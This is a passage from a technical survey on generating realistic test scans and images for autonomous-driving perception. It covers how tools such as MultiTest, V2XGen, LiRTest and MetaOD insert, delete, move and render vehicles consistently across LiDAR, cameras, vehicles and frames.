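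Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by reusing the recorded beams. They render a depth map of the new car as seen from the LiDAR and look up each recorded beam in it. If the beam would hit the car, they replace its recorded distance with the distance to the car. The new points then follow the sensor's real beam pattern without anyone having to enter its angles. However, datasets often store only the pulses that came back. A beam that went into open sky has no recorded point to change, so part of the new car may be missing.

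### Adding noise and dropping points

Ray casting places every point exactly on the car's surface, but real sensors make measurement errors. Gao and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise (small random errors that follow a bell curve). The HDL-64E has a typical accuracy of up to 2 cm, according to its data sheet. Fang and colleagues use smaller noise, 0.5 cm, with settings estimated from real data, and apply it to the distance along each beam. This matches how the sensor works, since it measures only distance and takes each beam's direction from its calibration.

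MultiTest also removes a small share of the new points at random, to imitate pulses that return too weak for the receiver to notice. Real missing points are less random. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, give an equation for the returned power. With the sensor's own properties and the losses in the air held fixed, it reduces to

returned power ∝ σ / R⁴,

where R is the distance to the target and σ, the target's cross-section, expresses how much light it sends back. For a fixed σ, moving the target from 10 m to 40 m cuts the returned power by a factor of 256. A car door usually catches the whole beam, and because the beam widens with distance, σ grows with R². The power then falls by a factor of 16.

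Material and angle also affect σ. Dark paint reflects little light, and a shiny door seen at a shallow angle reflects most of it away from the sensor, so missing points tend to form patches. A real black car seen at a shallow angle may lose most of a door, whereas randomly removing 5% of the 1,200 points at 10 m leaves 60 small gaps and a clear outline. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), which generates artificial scans for training detectors, comes closer to the real pattern by estimating how brightly each point would return and deleting points with estimates below zero.

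### Removing the points that no beam could reach

The tool has to remove the background points behind the whole car, including behind the parts where it has dropped the car's own points, because a car blocks a laser pulse even if the pulse never returns to the sensor.

According to the project's page on *sensor simulation*, MultiTest first computes the car's convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses it. It then uses the hull and the LiDAR's position to construct a pyramid-like region that widens with distance, and deletes all recorded points in the part behind the car. The deleted area can be large. A car 1.8 m wide and 10 m from the LiDAR hides a strip 3.6 m wide at 20 m. If the LiDAR is 1.7 m above a flat road, a beam that just clears a roof edge 1.5 m high at 10 m doesn't reach the road until 85 m.

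A convex hull also fills in gaps that a real beam could pass through, such as the space under the bumper, so MultiTest may delete a few too many points. Padusinski and colleagues trace a ray from the sensor to each recorded point and delete the point if the ray hits a detailed mesh of the inserted object, which leaves the gaps open. They use a mesh rather than the object's scanned points because a scan can have missing patches, and the background points behind those patches would not be deleted.

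Existing objects may hide part of the new car. Suppose the tester places it at 10 m, partly behind a van parked at 6 m. The space behind the van has no points because the laser never reached it, so a check only for existing points would accept the pose. Guo and colleagues delete the parts of the new car that existing objects hide. They also require that less than 90% of the new car be hidden from at least one of the cooperating vehicles.

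*Drivence* (2026) extends MultiTest to driving sequences. According to its *data generation* page, MultiTest handles only the case where the inserted car blocks the background. A car inserted behind other objects stays fully visible, as if the laser had passed through them. The page warns that such scenes can cause perception errors with no relevance to real driving. Drivence handles both cases.

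The single rule of keeping the nearest surface on each beam can also cover both cases. If a beam recorded a wall at 25 m and would hit the new car at 10 m, the scan should contain the point at 10 m. If it recorded the van at 6 m, the van's point should stay. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar insertion method. It projects the original and inserted points onto a range image, a grid with cells for the sensor's beam directions, and converts the result back into a point cloud. This removes the hidden points and fits the inserted object to the sensor's beam pattern.

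### What the virtual LiDAR leaves out

Ray casting gives each point a position, but a real LiDAR also records each point's intensity, the strength of the returned light. Many detectors take intensity as an input. According to *NIDAR* (2026), simulators built on graphics engines either omit intensity or estimate it with simple rules. CARLA, for example, computes it from distance alone, so a white car and a black one at the same distance would have the same intensity.

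Reflective materials can also change which points appear. Padusinski and colleagues scanned a paramedic's jacket and found that its reflective strips overexposed the sensor, which erased points on darker material nearby. They then tried several commercial simulators, which all made the strips brighter but didn't remove the neighbouring points. Number plates are reflective too, so a similar effect may occur on cars.

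A virtual LiDAR that stops each beam at the first surface records at most one point per pulse, but a real pulse can return several times. When a pulse hits a car window, part of the light may bounce off the glass and part off the seat behind it. Manivasagam and colleagues also show "ghost" points floating behind a truck, where a pulse had bounced off more than one surface before it returned. MultiTest's virtual LiDAR treats every window its beams hit as opaque.

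The sensor also takes time to scan the scene. Suppose a car 4 m long passes 2 m to the side of the LiDAR. It spans 90° of the sensor's view, which takes 25 ms to scan at 10 turns per second. If the car approaches at a relative speed of 30 m/s, it moves 75 cm in that time, so it looks about 75 cm too long or too short in the scan, depending on which way the LiDAR turns. An inserted car rendered at a single instant lacks this distortion. The effect is much smaller for a car 10 m ahead, because the laser crosses its rear in about 3 ms.

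Manivasagam and colleagues simulate this movement by giving each beam its own firing time and computing where the sensor and the other vehicles were at that moment. They use digital copies of real traffic scenes to compare the simulated scans with the real ones. These copies include each vehicle's recorded path, but a car inserted into a single scan has no recorded path, so a tester would first have to make up a speed for it.

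Simulated beams also have simplified geometry. Manivasagam and colleagues note that simulators typically use generic beam angles instead of the actual unit's calibrated angles. *Synth It Like KITTI* adds that the Velodyne sensor has two optical centres, whereas MultiTest sends all its rays from one.

Some of these omissions matter more than others. Manivasagam and colleagues list reflectance, the blur from moving vehicles, and the accurate shape of other road users among the things most worth modelling. A basic ray caster omits the first two, and the third depends on the car model that the tester inserts.

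### Which cars a tester can insert

MultiTest and V2XGen both take their cars from ShapeNet, a public collection of more than 220,000 3D models, 3,483 of them cars. Guo and colleagues use all the car models. Gao and colleagues removed damaged files and vehicles that are uncommon on the road, such as racing cars, and sorted the remaining 1,674 into sedans, coupes, SUVs, cabs and other cars.

This selection leaves out lorries, buses, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. It also favours ordinary cars in their usual state. A bicycle on the roof, an open boot or a trailer changes the outline that a LiDAR records, and cars like these may be the rarest in a detector's training data. Removing racing cars makes the tests more typical of daily traffic, but also excludes shapes that could reveal a weakness in the detector.

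The limit comes from the collection of models, since ray casting works with any mesh. MultiTest's *replication package* includes instructions for supplying other models. One source is real traffic, which *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, 2020) used to build a catalogue of vehicle meshes by driving a fleet through several cities and combining LiDAR data over time. Such a catalogue includes whatever vehicles the fleet encountered, but a vehicle scanned from only one side will have gaps in its mesh.

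### More faithful insertion since 2025

Recent methods try to supply what ray casting leaves out by computing more of the physics, learning from recordings or measuring real objects.

The insertion method in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* computes each point's intensity from the object's reflectivity, the distance, and the angle between the beam and the surface. The reflectivity values are based on measurements of real objects. The method then scales the result to the average intensity of the scan and adds a little noise. A tester could add this step to a tool like MultiTest without replacing the rest of the tool, provided someone has assigned materials to the car models.

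*GS-LiDAR* (2025) simulates scans of a recorded street from a new position, so it can learn intensities and missing points from the street's own scans. It represents the street as many soft, partly transparent shapes called Gaussians. Each has an intensity and a probability that a pulse fails to return, and both change with the viewing direction. A neural network then corrects the pattern of missing points across the whole scan, taking distances and intensities into account.

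*AETHER* (2026), a system for testing driving software in reconstructed streets, renders the camera images and the LiDAR scan from the same Gaussians, including those of inserted vehicles. It also learns which beam directions tend to return nothing, for example because part of the recording car is in the way. No LiDAR ever scanned the inserted vehicles, so each gets the median LiDAR properties of the foreground objects in the scene. A black van and a white taxi inserted into the same scene would differ in shape but have the same LiDAR properties.

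*MObI* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by removing noise step by step, instead of a 3D model of the vehicle. Given one photograph of an object and a 3D box, the network fills in the object in the camera image and the LiDAR scan together. A tester can therefore insert any vehicle that appears in a photograph, including those missing from ShapeNet. Unlike ray casting, however, a learned generator does not guarantee that each point lies on a surface the laser could have hit.

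Padusinski and colleagues scanned real objects with the sensor they wanted to test. They dressed mannequins as pedestrians, a postal worker and a firefighter, scanned them indoors at distances of up to 35 m, and inserted the scans into street scenes, so the intensities, missing points and effects of reflective clothing are real. To check the result, they placed a mannequin in front of five backgrounds, scanned each scene with and without it, and rebuilt the scan with the mannequin by inserting its points into the scan without it. The rebuilt scans had similarity scores of 98.8% to 99.7%, against 99.96% for two real scans taken seconds apart. Because the inserted points came from the same scan used for comparison, the scores mainly show that the method removes the right background points.

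Measuring cars this way would take far more work. Each model needs its own scans at many distances and angles, and a tester who changes the LiDAR or its mounting has to repeat them all. With MultiTest, the tester would only need to change the virtual sensor's settings.

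## How is a vehicle already in the scene removed, moved, turned or resized?

Deleting a car from a recorded scan exposes an area that the LiDAR never recorded, because the car blocked the beams. The tester can easily cut out the car's points using its labelled box, but then has to fill in the road and objects behind it. Moving, turning or resizing a car raises the same problem, because each can expose ground that the car used to hide.

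### The empty shadow behind a deleted car

For example, a car 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high might have its rear 15 m from a LiDAR like KITTI's, mounted 1.7 m above a flat road. About 40 columns and 13 rows of beams hit the rear and produce roughly 520 points. If the tester only deletes these points, the scan has no returns from those beams. The beams all point slightly downwards, so in an empty street they would hit the road or something standing on it, although the farthest returns might be too weak to register. The gap is 3 m wide at 25 m from the LiDAR and 4.8 m wide at 40 m, and on a flat road it continues for more than 100 m.

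Real cars also leave gaps like this, so a detector trained on real scans may have learned to associate the gap with a car. If it reports a car where only the gap remains, it violates the deletion relation, even though no LiDAR would record an empty street with such a gap. Plain deletion can also make a test too easy. If a deleted van had hidden a parked car, the parked car stays missing from the scan, so the detector never has to find it.

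If the bounding box is slightly too small, points from a wing mirror or bumper stay behind, floating above the road. If it reaches below the tyres, the edit takes some road points along with the vehicle.

### How V2XGen fills the gap

Guo and colleagues delete vehicles in order to change which objects hide which, since this may affect how confident a detector is about the rest. V2XGen picks a labelled vehicle at random, but never one of the connected vehicles that share their sensor data. It then edits each recording vehicle's scan in four steps:

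1. It converts the position of the labelled box into that vehicle's coordinates and deletes every point inside the box.
2. It works out which region the deleted vehicle had hidden from that LiDAR.
3. It joins the recorded road points into a mesh and casts the virtual LiDAR's rays at the part of the mesh in the hidden region.
4. It looks for other labelled boxes that overlap the hidden region, puts a 3D model of the same size at each one, and casts rays at the models.

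The third step restores the scan lines, which are rings of road points spaced more widely farther from the sensor. Filling the gap with evenly scattered points would get the road's height right, but a rotating LiDAR could not record that pattern.

Guo and colleagues compared V2XGen with earlier methods, including plain deletion. V2XGen's scans were closer to real ones in a statistical comparison, and most of the 22 people they surveyed found its deletions more natural.

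### What the repair makes up

The new road surface is an estimate based on the road around the gap, and it should be a good one if the road is smooth. For example, if the road slopes down at 2% on both sides of its centre line and a 3 m wide gap is centred on that line, a flat patch across the gap is at most 3 cm too low, not much more than the LiDAR's error of about 2 cm. But any pothole or debris entirely inside the gap will be missing. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the road from a mesh may introduce errors.

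Restoring the objects behind a deleted car takes more guesswork. V2XGen takes their positions and sizes from the labels but their shapes from a collection of 3D models, so an old estate car may be replaced by a new saloon with the same dimensions. Deleting one van in front of three parked cars puts three models into the scene, and the detector must find all three. If the detector misses one, the tester can't be sure that it would have missed the real car.

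The four steps can't restore objects without labels. In V2V4Real, one of the two datasets that Guo and colleagues use, only vehicles have boxes, so a pedestrian or a hedge behind the deleted car stays missing, and a wall there keeps a car-shaped hole. If a dataset was recorded by a single vehicle, its annotators may also never have seen a car that was completely hidden. The edited scan would then show empty road where that car stood.

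A single scan isn't enough to confirm the filled points, but a tester could sometimes compare them with a second view of the hidden area. Another connected vehicle may have recorded that view, or the same vehicle may have recorded it a second later from farther along the road. The comparison works only if nothing in the area moved between the two scans.

Ho, Thach and Zhu (2024), in *LiDAR-EDIT*, fill the gaps with a generative model, a neural network trained on real scans to predict what usually lies there. The model can restore walls and plants as well as road. Because they had no record of what stood behind real objects, they tested the model by erasing background that the LiDAR had recorded, having the model fill it in, and comparing the result with the original points.

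Artificial gaps are a fair test of how well the model continues a road or a wall, but a weaker test of how well it fills the areas behind parked cars, which may contain other parked cars and kerbs more often than a random patch does. If a detector reports a car in an area filled this way, the tester can't be sure whether the detector or the filling caused the error.

### Streets with nothing hidden

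A tester with a complete model of the street doesn't have to guess what was behind a removed car. Manivasagam builds one for *LiDARsim* by combining scans from many real drives, so an area that a car hid on one drive may be visible on another. There is some evidence that the simulated scans are realistic. A network trained to label points on 5,000 of them did almost as well on real scans as one trained on real data. Guo and colleagues object that such methods need extensive scanning and detailed maps. V2XGen edits existing scans instead, but it has to invent the areas behind deleted cars.

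A driving simulator also avoids the problem, because the simulated scene already contains whatever is behind a removed car. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) presents SimsV, a tool that tests the perception module of Baidu's Apollo. Its six operators change the obstacles in a simulated scene, for example by adding or removing one, and the simulator then generates new sensor data. The street and the sensor are both artificial, however. Padusinski and colleagues point out that simulations give testers control but lack physical effects such as the way different materials reflect the laser.

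### Three edits built from deletion and insertion

V2XGen moves, turns or resizes a car by deleting it, filling the gap, and inserting a car with the new position, heading or size. The inserted car goes through the same ray casting as any other, so it has the right number of points for its distance and hides what is behind it. The table shows what Guo and colleagues allow each edit to change.

| Edit | What changes | Limits |
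|---|---|---|
| Translation | Position on the road (x and y), with the height z recomputed | The car must stay on the road |
| Rotation | Heading | 5° to 30° to either side |
| Scaling | Length, width and height, each by its own factor | 0.9 to 1.1 |

Recomputing the height matters most on slopes. If a road climbs at 5% and the tester moves a car 10 m up it without changing z, the car ends up 50 cm too low, with its wheels underground. The height also needs correcting after resizing. If a car 1.5 m high is made 10% taller, its centre has to rise by 7.5 cm to keep its tyres on the surface.

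An inserted car can be at the correct height but have the wrong tilt. If it stays level on the 5% slope and its axles are 2.6 m apart, one axle is 6.5 cm too low and the other 6.5 cm too high. This error is small compared with the 19 cm between beams at 25 m, but close to the LiDAR the wheels could appear cut off by the road.

### What the limits guarantee

The scaling limits are cautious. A car 4 m long stays between 3.6 m and 4.4 m, well within the range of real cars. Guo and colleagues introduce scaling partly because real shapes vary so much, from flat sports cars to round vintage ones, but a 10% change doesn't turn an ordinary saloon into either. Choosing a different 3D model adds more variety than stretching the same one. Because V2XGen draws the three scaling factors separately, it can also produce a car 10% longer and 10% lower, with proportions that may not match any real car.

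Guo and colleagues chose 30° as the largest rotation so that a car keeps its original direction of movement. They had badly parked cars, aggressive lane changes and skids in mind, and they admit that some of the results may be physically implausible. A car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide, turned by 30°, takes up 3.6 m across the road, about the width of a lane. A lane change rarely turns a car that far at normal speeds. At 50 km/h, a car that moves 3.5 m sideways in 3 s has an average heading of only about 5° to the lane. At 15 km/h, the average heading for the same manoeuvre is about 16°. A heading of 30° is more likely in a car that is parking, skidding or turning at a junction.

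If a detector stops detecting a car when it is turned by 30° in the middle of a straight lane, the detector has a real weakness, provided the edited scan is sound. A skidding car can sit at that angle, and other vehicles need to detect it. But the failure doesn't show how often the weakness would matter in traffic, because V2XGen doesn't choose headings by how common they are.

Translation, or moving a vehicle, has the loosest limits. V2XGen keeps the car on the road but sets no maximum distance, and Guo and colleagues say that a moved car may occasionally face against the traffic. For example, a car moved 3.5 m to the left without being turned may end up in the oncoming lane, facing the wrong way. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car moved 20 m along the road should turn by about 11°, or it will point towards the edge of its lane. Guo and colleagues lacked the lane-level data to prevent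 these errors, but say they could add a detailed map to the tool.

As a further safeguard, V2XGen keeps an edited scene only if a single-vehicle detector finds the edited car in the scan from at least one of the recording vehicles. This removes scenes in which the car is too badly rendered to be detected in any scan. It may also remove some realistic cars that are hard to detect, which are often the most useful tests. When a car has been deleted, the check can't catch a badly filled gap, because there is no edited car to find.

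Guo and colleagues also compared the five edits by applying each one once to every scene in half of their test data. Rotation reduced average precision (AP) the most and insertion the least. They attribute rotation's effect to the unusual headings. Insertion has an advantage in this comparison because it leaves the recorded cars in place and creates no gap to fill. Rotating, moving and resizing a car all require deleting it and filling the gap, so the filling alone doesn't explain why rotation reduced AP more than moving or resizing did.

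Some of the lost AP may come from cars that the detector found but placed inaccurately. If a detector finds a turned car but draws its box along the lane, the box overlaps the correct one less. After a turn of 30°, such a box still passes the IoU threshold, but a small error in position can put it below.

### Shifting the recorded points

LiRTest, which An Guo, Yang Feng and Zhenyu Chen presented in 2022, uses a simpler method. Guo and Chen later worked on V2XGen as well. LiRTest's affine operators move, turn or resize an object by applying one formula to all of its recorded points. For a car that faces along the x-axis, the formula can be written as

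p′ = c + R S (p − c) + t,

where p is a recorded point and c is the centre of the car's box. S stretches the car along its length, width and height, R turns it around a vertical line through its centre, and t shifts it. For a pure move, R and S change nothing and the formula reduces to p′ = p + t.

An example shows the difference from V2XGen. Suppose the car from the start of this section is directly ahead, with its rear at 15 m, and the tester moves it to 25 m. The affine method adds 10 m to the forward coordinate of all 520 points. Re-rendering deletes the points, fills the gap and casts rays at a model of a car at 25 m. The table compares the two scans, assuming that every pulse returns and the road is otherwise empty.

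| | Shifted points | Re-rendered car |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the car's rear | about 520 | about 190 |
| Vertical gap between rows on the rear | 11 cm | 19 cm |
| Road points in the gap between 15 m and 25 m | none | about 240 |
| Beams that pass beside the car and hit the road behind it | none | about 110 |
| Source of the car's shape | the recorded car | a 3D model |

Like any car copied from closer to the sensor, the shifted car has too many points, 2.7 times as many as a real car at 25 m, and its rows of points don't line up with the laser beams. The 10 m of road in front of it is blank across the width of the old gap, although nothing would block the laser there. At 25 m, the gap is 3 m wide and the car only 1.8 m, which also leaves a blank strip of 60 cm on each side of the car.

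The extra points make the car easier to detect, so the detector may pass a test that it would fail with a real car at 25 m. But the missing road makes the scene unlike anything a LiDAR records, so the detector may also fail for a reason that never occurs in traffic. A tester can't tell from the result alone which effect was stronger.

The direction of the move matters too. When the car moves straight back, its new position lies inside the old gap, so there are hardly any background points to remove. If the tester moves it 3.5 m sideways instead, the tester also has to delete the recorded road behind the new position, or the laser will seem to pass through the car. Moving the car along a circle around the LiDAR, as Padusinski and colleagues do with scanned objects, keeps the point density right because the distance doesn't change, but it still leaves a gap at the old position.

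Re-rendering corrects the pattern of points but replaces the real car with a model, which loses the recorded effects of the car's paint, windows and movement. A basic ray caster leaves out motion blur and multiple returns, which Manivasagam and colleagues found to matter strongly for realism. Shifting the recorded points keeps traces of both, but as they were recorded at the car's old position.

Because of this replacement, a detector that fails after a move may have trouble with either the new position or the model. One way to tell which is to delete the car and insert the model at exactly the old position. If the detector misses the model there too, the move wasn't the cause.

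A tester could also keep more of the car's real shape by fitting a surface to its recorded points and casting rays at that surface. In the example, this would give the rear about 190 points on the correct beams. The method works best when the same side of the car still faces the LiDAR. A 30° rotation may expose a side that the LiDAR never recorded. Ho and colleagues use generative models to complete these missing parts, so some of the car is again a guess.

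Guo, Feng and Chen tested several 3D object detectors with LiRTest and found wrong outputs under various driving conditions. Retraining with the edited scans improved the detectors' precision. The edited scans also activated different neurons in the networks, which testers often take as a sign that a test exercises new behaviour. But unrealistic points could have the same effect, so this doesn't show that the tests were good. When Guo and colleagues built V2XGen, they compared its scans with those from other methods, including LiRTest's for moving, turning and resizing vehicles, and V2XGen's were more realistic.

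### Relations for objects and mutations of real scans

In *MetaLiDAR* (2024), Yang, Huang and colleagues propose three object-level relations and edit scans with three transformation modules. They tested five LiDAR detectors and found 181,547 inconsistent behaviours, or about 36,000 per detector. This total grows with the number of tests, so it is not a failure rate. Retraining on the edited scans made the detectors more robust. Yang and colleagues describe their edited scans as natural-looking, which is a weaker standard than agreement with the sensor's beams. The 520 shifted points in the example above would also look like a car to most people, perhaps more so than the 190 points of a correct scan.

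In *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) apply mutations to real scans, changing the content of the scene. A mutation may change the scene in any way that preserves what they call realism invariants, which are properties that must still hold after the edit. V2XGen's rule that a car must stand on the road is a similar constraint.

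Christian and colleagues allow this freedom deliberately. They look for inputs that existing datasets rarely contain, because they expect dangerous errors in rare situations. A car turned 30° in its lane would suit this aim because it is rare, as long as its points met the invariants.

Their tests are for semantic segmentation, which labels each point, rather than for detectors that return boxes. If a tester deletes a car and fills the gap with 400 road points, a detector only has to report no car there, whereas a segmentation network has to label all 400 points as road. Every invented point can affect the segmentation score, so bad filling could do more harm, but the tester doesn't need to decide how much two boxes must overlap.

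Christian and colleagues generated more than 50,000 tests for five segmentation systems. Some tests led to errors that could have had real consequences on the road, and few of the reported errors were false alarms. The 50,000 figure isn't comparable to MetaLiDAR's 181,547 inconsistencies because it counts tests. According to the conference's *Artifact* (2023) page, the tool is public and comes with versions of all the systems it was used on, so other researchers can examine the results.

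## How is an edited vehicle made to look right to cameras and to agree across sensors, viewpoints and frames?

A vehicle added to a camera image needs the right size, lighting and shadow for its place in the scene. If other sensors recorded the same scene, their data must show the same vehicle in the same place. The simplest image edits paste in a vehicle cut from another photograph, so its paint and reflections are real but it has no position in 3D.

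### Pasting objects from other photographs

MetaOD, the tool from *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, makes test images by extracting, selecting and inserting objects. To extract them, it uses a neural network called YOLACT to outline every object in a collection of photographs, then cuts the objects out. Wang and Su obtained 5,843 objects in 79 classes from 1,000 photographs, but kept only the largest 10% in each class because many cut-outs were tiny or showed only a fragment of an object.

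MetaOD chooses which cut-out car to add to a street photograph by comparing image hashes, which are short codes that are similar for images with similar pixels. It averages the hashes of the cars already in the photograph, picks the cut-out car with the closest hash, and resizes it to the average size of those cars. The added car usually has a similar texture and resolution to its surroundings. But the hash doesn't capture what the pixels depict, so the car may face in a direction that makes no sense on that road.

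MetaOD then inserts the car close to an existing object, without overlapping it. When Wang and Su pasted a bird into 50 photographs, placing it near an existing object caused 2,529 detection errors across eight detectors, compared with 1,454 for random positions. If an insertion causes an error, MetaOD moves the inserted object towards the centre of the other objects and keeps the new positions that still cause errors.

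None of these steps uses distance. With a level camera 1.6 m above a flat road and a focal length of 700 pixels, an object of height H at distance Z appears 700 × H/Z pixels tall. A car 1.5 m tall is 105 pixels tall at 10 m and 21 pixels tall at 50 m. If the photograph contains these two cars, MetaOD makes the new one 63 pixels tall, the right size for a car at 16.7 m.

Now suppose MetaOD puts the new car beside the one at 50 m, with both cars' tyres at the same height in the image. The picture could show a car 4.5 m tall standing on the road at 50 m, or a normal car at 16.7 m floating about 1.1 m above the road. Beside the car at 10 m, the same cut-out would look only 90 cm tall.

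A camera-only 3D detector must estimate distance from cues such as a car's apparent size and where its tyres meet the road. Here those cues imply different distances, so no 3D box is correct for the inserted car. This is acceptable in MetaOD because it tests 2D detectors and ignores the detection of the inserted object.

### Rendering the car with the recording camera's settings

MultiTest starts from a position on the road and renders a 3D model of the car there. The position comes from the LiDAR scan, so Gao and colleagues first convert it into the camera's coordinates:

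p_cam = T p_LiDAR,

where T is a matrix that combines a rotation with a shift. The dataset's calibration files supply it, because the distance and angle between the two sensors are fixed on the car.

For example, suppose the camera is 30 cm in front of the LiDAR and 10 cm lower. The centre of an inserted car is 20.3 m ahead of the LiDAR, 3 m to the left and 0.95 m below it. From the camera, the centre is 20 m ahead, 3 m to the left and 0.85 m below. With a focal length of 700 pixels, it appears 700 × 3/20 = 105 pixels left of the image centre and about 30 pixels below it.

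MultiTest then places the model at this position in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, and renders it with a virtual camera. The virtual camera has the same resolution, lens and calibration as the one that recorded the scene, which for KITTI is a PointGray Flea2. This gives the inserted car the correct perspective. For example, a car twice as far away appears half as tall, and a car to the left shows some of its right side.

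Small calibration errors matter most for distant cars. If the virtual camera points 1° too far to one side, the rendered car moves by about 12 pixels. The rear of a car 1.8 m wide is 63 pixels across at 20 m but only about 32 at 40 m, so the same error moves the more distant car by more than a third of its width.

A rendered car often looks too bright or too clean for a photograph taken on a dull day. Gao and colleagues use a neural network called S2CRNet to adjust the car's colours to the scene's lighting and colour balance. The network changes only the inserted car, so it can't add a shadow to the road beneath, and without one even a correctly placed car may seem to hover.

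Finally, MultiTest determines which parts of the inserted car the camera could see. It records the distance from the camera to the centre of each object, and draws the new car only over pixels that belong to something farther away. This works well for cars that are some distance apart, but it can fail for long vehicles because it uses only one distance per object. Suppose a lorry 12 m long is one lane to the left of the camera, with its rear 10 m ahead, and the tester inserts a car two lanes to the left, with its centre 14 m ahead. The back of the lorry should hide part of the car. But the lorry's centre is 16 m ahead, so MultiTest treats the car as nearer and draws it over the lorry. Comparing distances pixel by pixel would avoid this mistake.

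### Agreement between the camera and the LiDAR

MultiTest uses one 3D model and one pose for both sensors, so the image and the point cloud show the same car. Detectors that combine the sensors depend on this. Gao and colleagues tested three, each with a different way of combining the data:

- CLOCs runs a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately and merges their results.
- EPNet exchanges information between its camera and LiDAR networks at several stages.
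- FConv uses one sensor's data to guide the processing of the other's, for example by using boxes found in the image to decide which part of the point cloud to search.

A mismatch could easily mislead a detector like FConv. If the LiDAR shows a car 20 m straight ahead and the image shows it 2 m farther left, the wedge of space behind the image box contains none of the car's points. The detector would search the wrong place and miss the car, but properly calibrated sensors would not record such a scene.

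Gao and colleagues compared MultiTest with a method that copies a car's photograph and its LiDAR points from another recording. The method can rotate the points to fit the new pose but not the photograph, so the car's heading often differs between the image and the LiDAR data. Combining MetaOD with the LiDAR tool TauLiM was worse, because the car and its position were selected separately in each tool. The combination scored only 0.01 for overlap between the two positions, where 1 is perfect.

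Real sensors are less closely aligned than MultiTest's virtual ones. They may record at slightly different moments, and their calibration can drift. A detector that performs well on MultiTest's cars may still perform poorly when a real image and point cloud are a few centimetres or milliseconds apart.

### One car seen by several vehicles

In cooperative perception, several vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect objects it can't see well alone. An inserted car must look right from every vehicle's position. If a tester edited each scan separately, the inserted car might end up in different places, and the shared data would show the detector two cars or one smeared car.

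Guo and colleagues avoid this in V2XGen by giving the car a single position in world coordinates, a map frame that all the vehicles share. For each vehicle V, they compute

p_V = T_V p_world.

T_V is a 3×4 matrix. Its first three columns rotate the world axes to match the vehicle's, and its last column shifts the origin to the vehicle's LiDAR. The values change as the vehicle moves, so each scan needs its own matrix.

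Take two vehicles on a straight road, each with a LiDAR 1.7 m above the ground. Vehicle A is at the origin and drives along the x-axis. Vehicle B comes towards it in the opposite lane, at x = 50 m and y = 3.5 m. Because B faces the other way, its matrix reverses both horizontal axes:

```
        | −1   0   0   50.0 |
T_B  =  |  0  −1   0    3.5 |
        |  0   0   1   −1.7 |
```

The tester inserts a car 20 m straight ahead of A, in A's lane and facing the same way as A, with its centre at (20, 0, 0.75). Multiplying T_B by (20, 0, 0.75, 1) gives (30, 3.5, −0.95), so B should see the car 30 m ahead and 3.5 m to its left.

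The two scans contain different parts of the car. A records about 370 points on the rear if the LiDAR is like KITTI's. B records about 150 points on the front and a narrow strip of the left side.

The inserted car may also be hidden from one vehicle but not the other. If a van is driving between A and the car, A may record no points on the car while B has a clear view. V2XGen therefore casts rays and works out the hidden parts separately for each vehicle. The detector should still use B's data to report a car that A can't see, and engineers developed cooperative perception for situations like this.

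A position must also be valid from every viewpoint. V2XGen discards a position if it is off the road or causes a collision in any of the scans, because one vehicle may have recorded a kerb or a parked car that another couldn't see.

Guo and colleagues point out that vehicles in real traffic only estimate their relative positions. If B's estimate of its own heading is off by 1°, a car 30 m from B shifts sideways by about 52 cm in the data A receives. That shift alone lowers the bird's-eye IoU of a box 4 m long and 2 m wide to about 0.59. V2XGen's inserted cars line up exactly under the dataset's matrices, but any errors in those matrices misalign the recorded cars, so the inserted cars may be slightly easier to detect.

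V2XGen edits only point clouds. Extending it to images would require a virtual camera for every camera on every vehicle, and the car's colour would have to suit each camera's exposure and the direction of the light.

### One object across several frames

Several frames recorded by one vehicle raise the same geometric problem as frames from several vehicles, because each frame has its own viewpoint. If the recording car drives at 10 m/s and takes ten frames per second, a parked car 20 m ahead must be 19 m ahead in the next frame. The tester can fix the parked car's position in world coordinates and convert it to the recording car's coordinates for each frame. For a moving object, the tester must also define a path.

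*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) edits several camera views and several moments at once. It inserts a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into real recordings to test whether driving models brake for obstacles. The recording car's later path is known, so the obstacle is placed where the recording car's front bumper was 0.5 to 2 seconds later.

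The crossing pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and reaches the meeting point at the chosen moment. One of the two datasets supplies four frames, half a second apart. If the pedestrian is due to arrive two seconds after the latest frame, the pedestrian must be 4.9 m from the meeting point in the earliest frame, then 4.2 m, 3.5 m and 2.8 m in the next three. Otherwise, the input to a model that uses past frames could show the pedestrian jumping or walking at an impossible speed.

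Theodoridis and colleagues render the objects in Blender, using 42 models of people and seven of vehicles, and hide any parts that the existing scene would cover. They also add a contact shadow, the dark patch where an object meets the ground. The shadow makes the object appear to rest on the road and makes its distance easier to judge.

In a check of the edited front-camera images, D-FINE-X, an existing 2D detector, found the inserted object in 99.3% of them. The objects are therefore easy to recognise, but a 2D detector might also recognise a cardboard cut-out of a car, and it doesn't check the object's distance. Retraining gave stronger evidence of realism. After a short round of training on edited scenes with rendered objects, ReCogDrive, one of the driving models, also braked better for obstacles in fully real scenes.

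ReactBench-AD changes only the pixels of the inserted object and its shadow, so any change in the model's planned path must come from that object. Limiting edits in this way is equally useful in a metamorphic test.

### Rebuilding the street from Gaussians

Rendering a new car onto a recorded image doesn't help a tester move a car already in it, because the image doesn't show the car's other sides or the road behind it. Many recent methods instead rebuild the whole street in 3D from the recorded video. They represent it with Gaussians, the soft, partly transparent shapes that GS-LiDAR and AETHER use for LiDAR scans. For camera images, each Gaussian has a position, a size and shape, an opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing direction.

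To compute the colour C of a pixel, the renderer sorts the Gaussians that cover it from front to back and blends them:

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …,

where c is a Gaussian's colour and α its opacity at that pixel. If the front Gaussian has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the colour, which leaves 20% for whatever is behind them. A car is a group of Gaussians, so a tester can move or turn it by moving the group, then render the street from any camera position.

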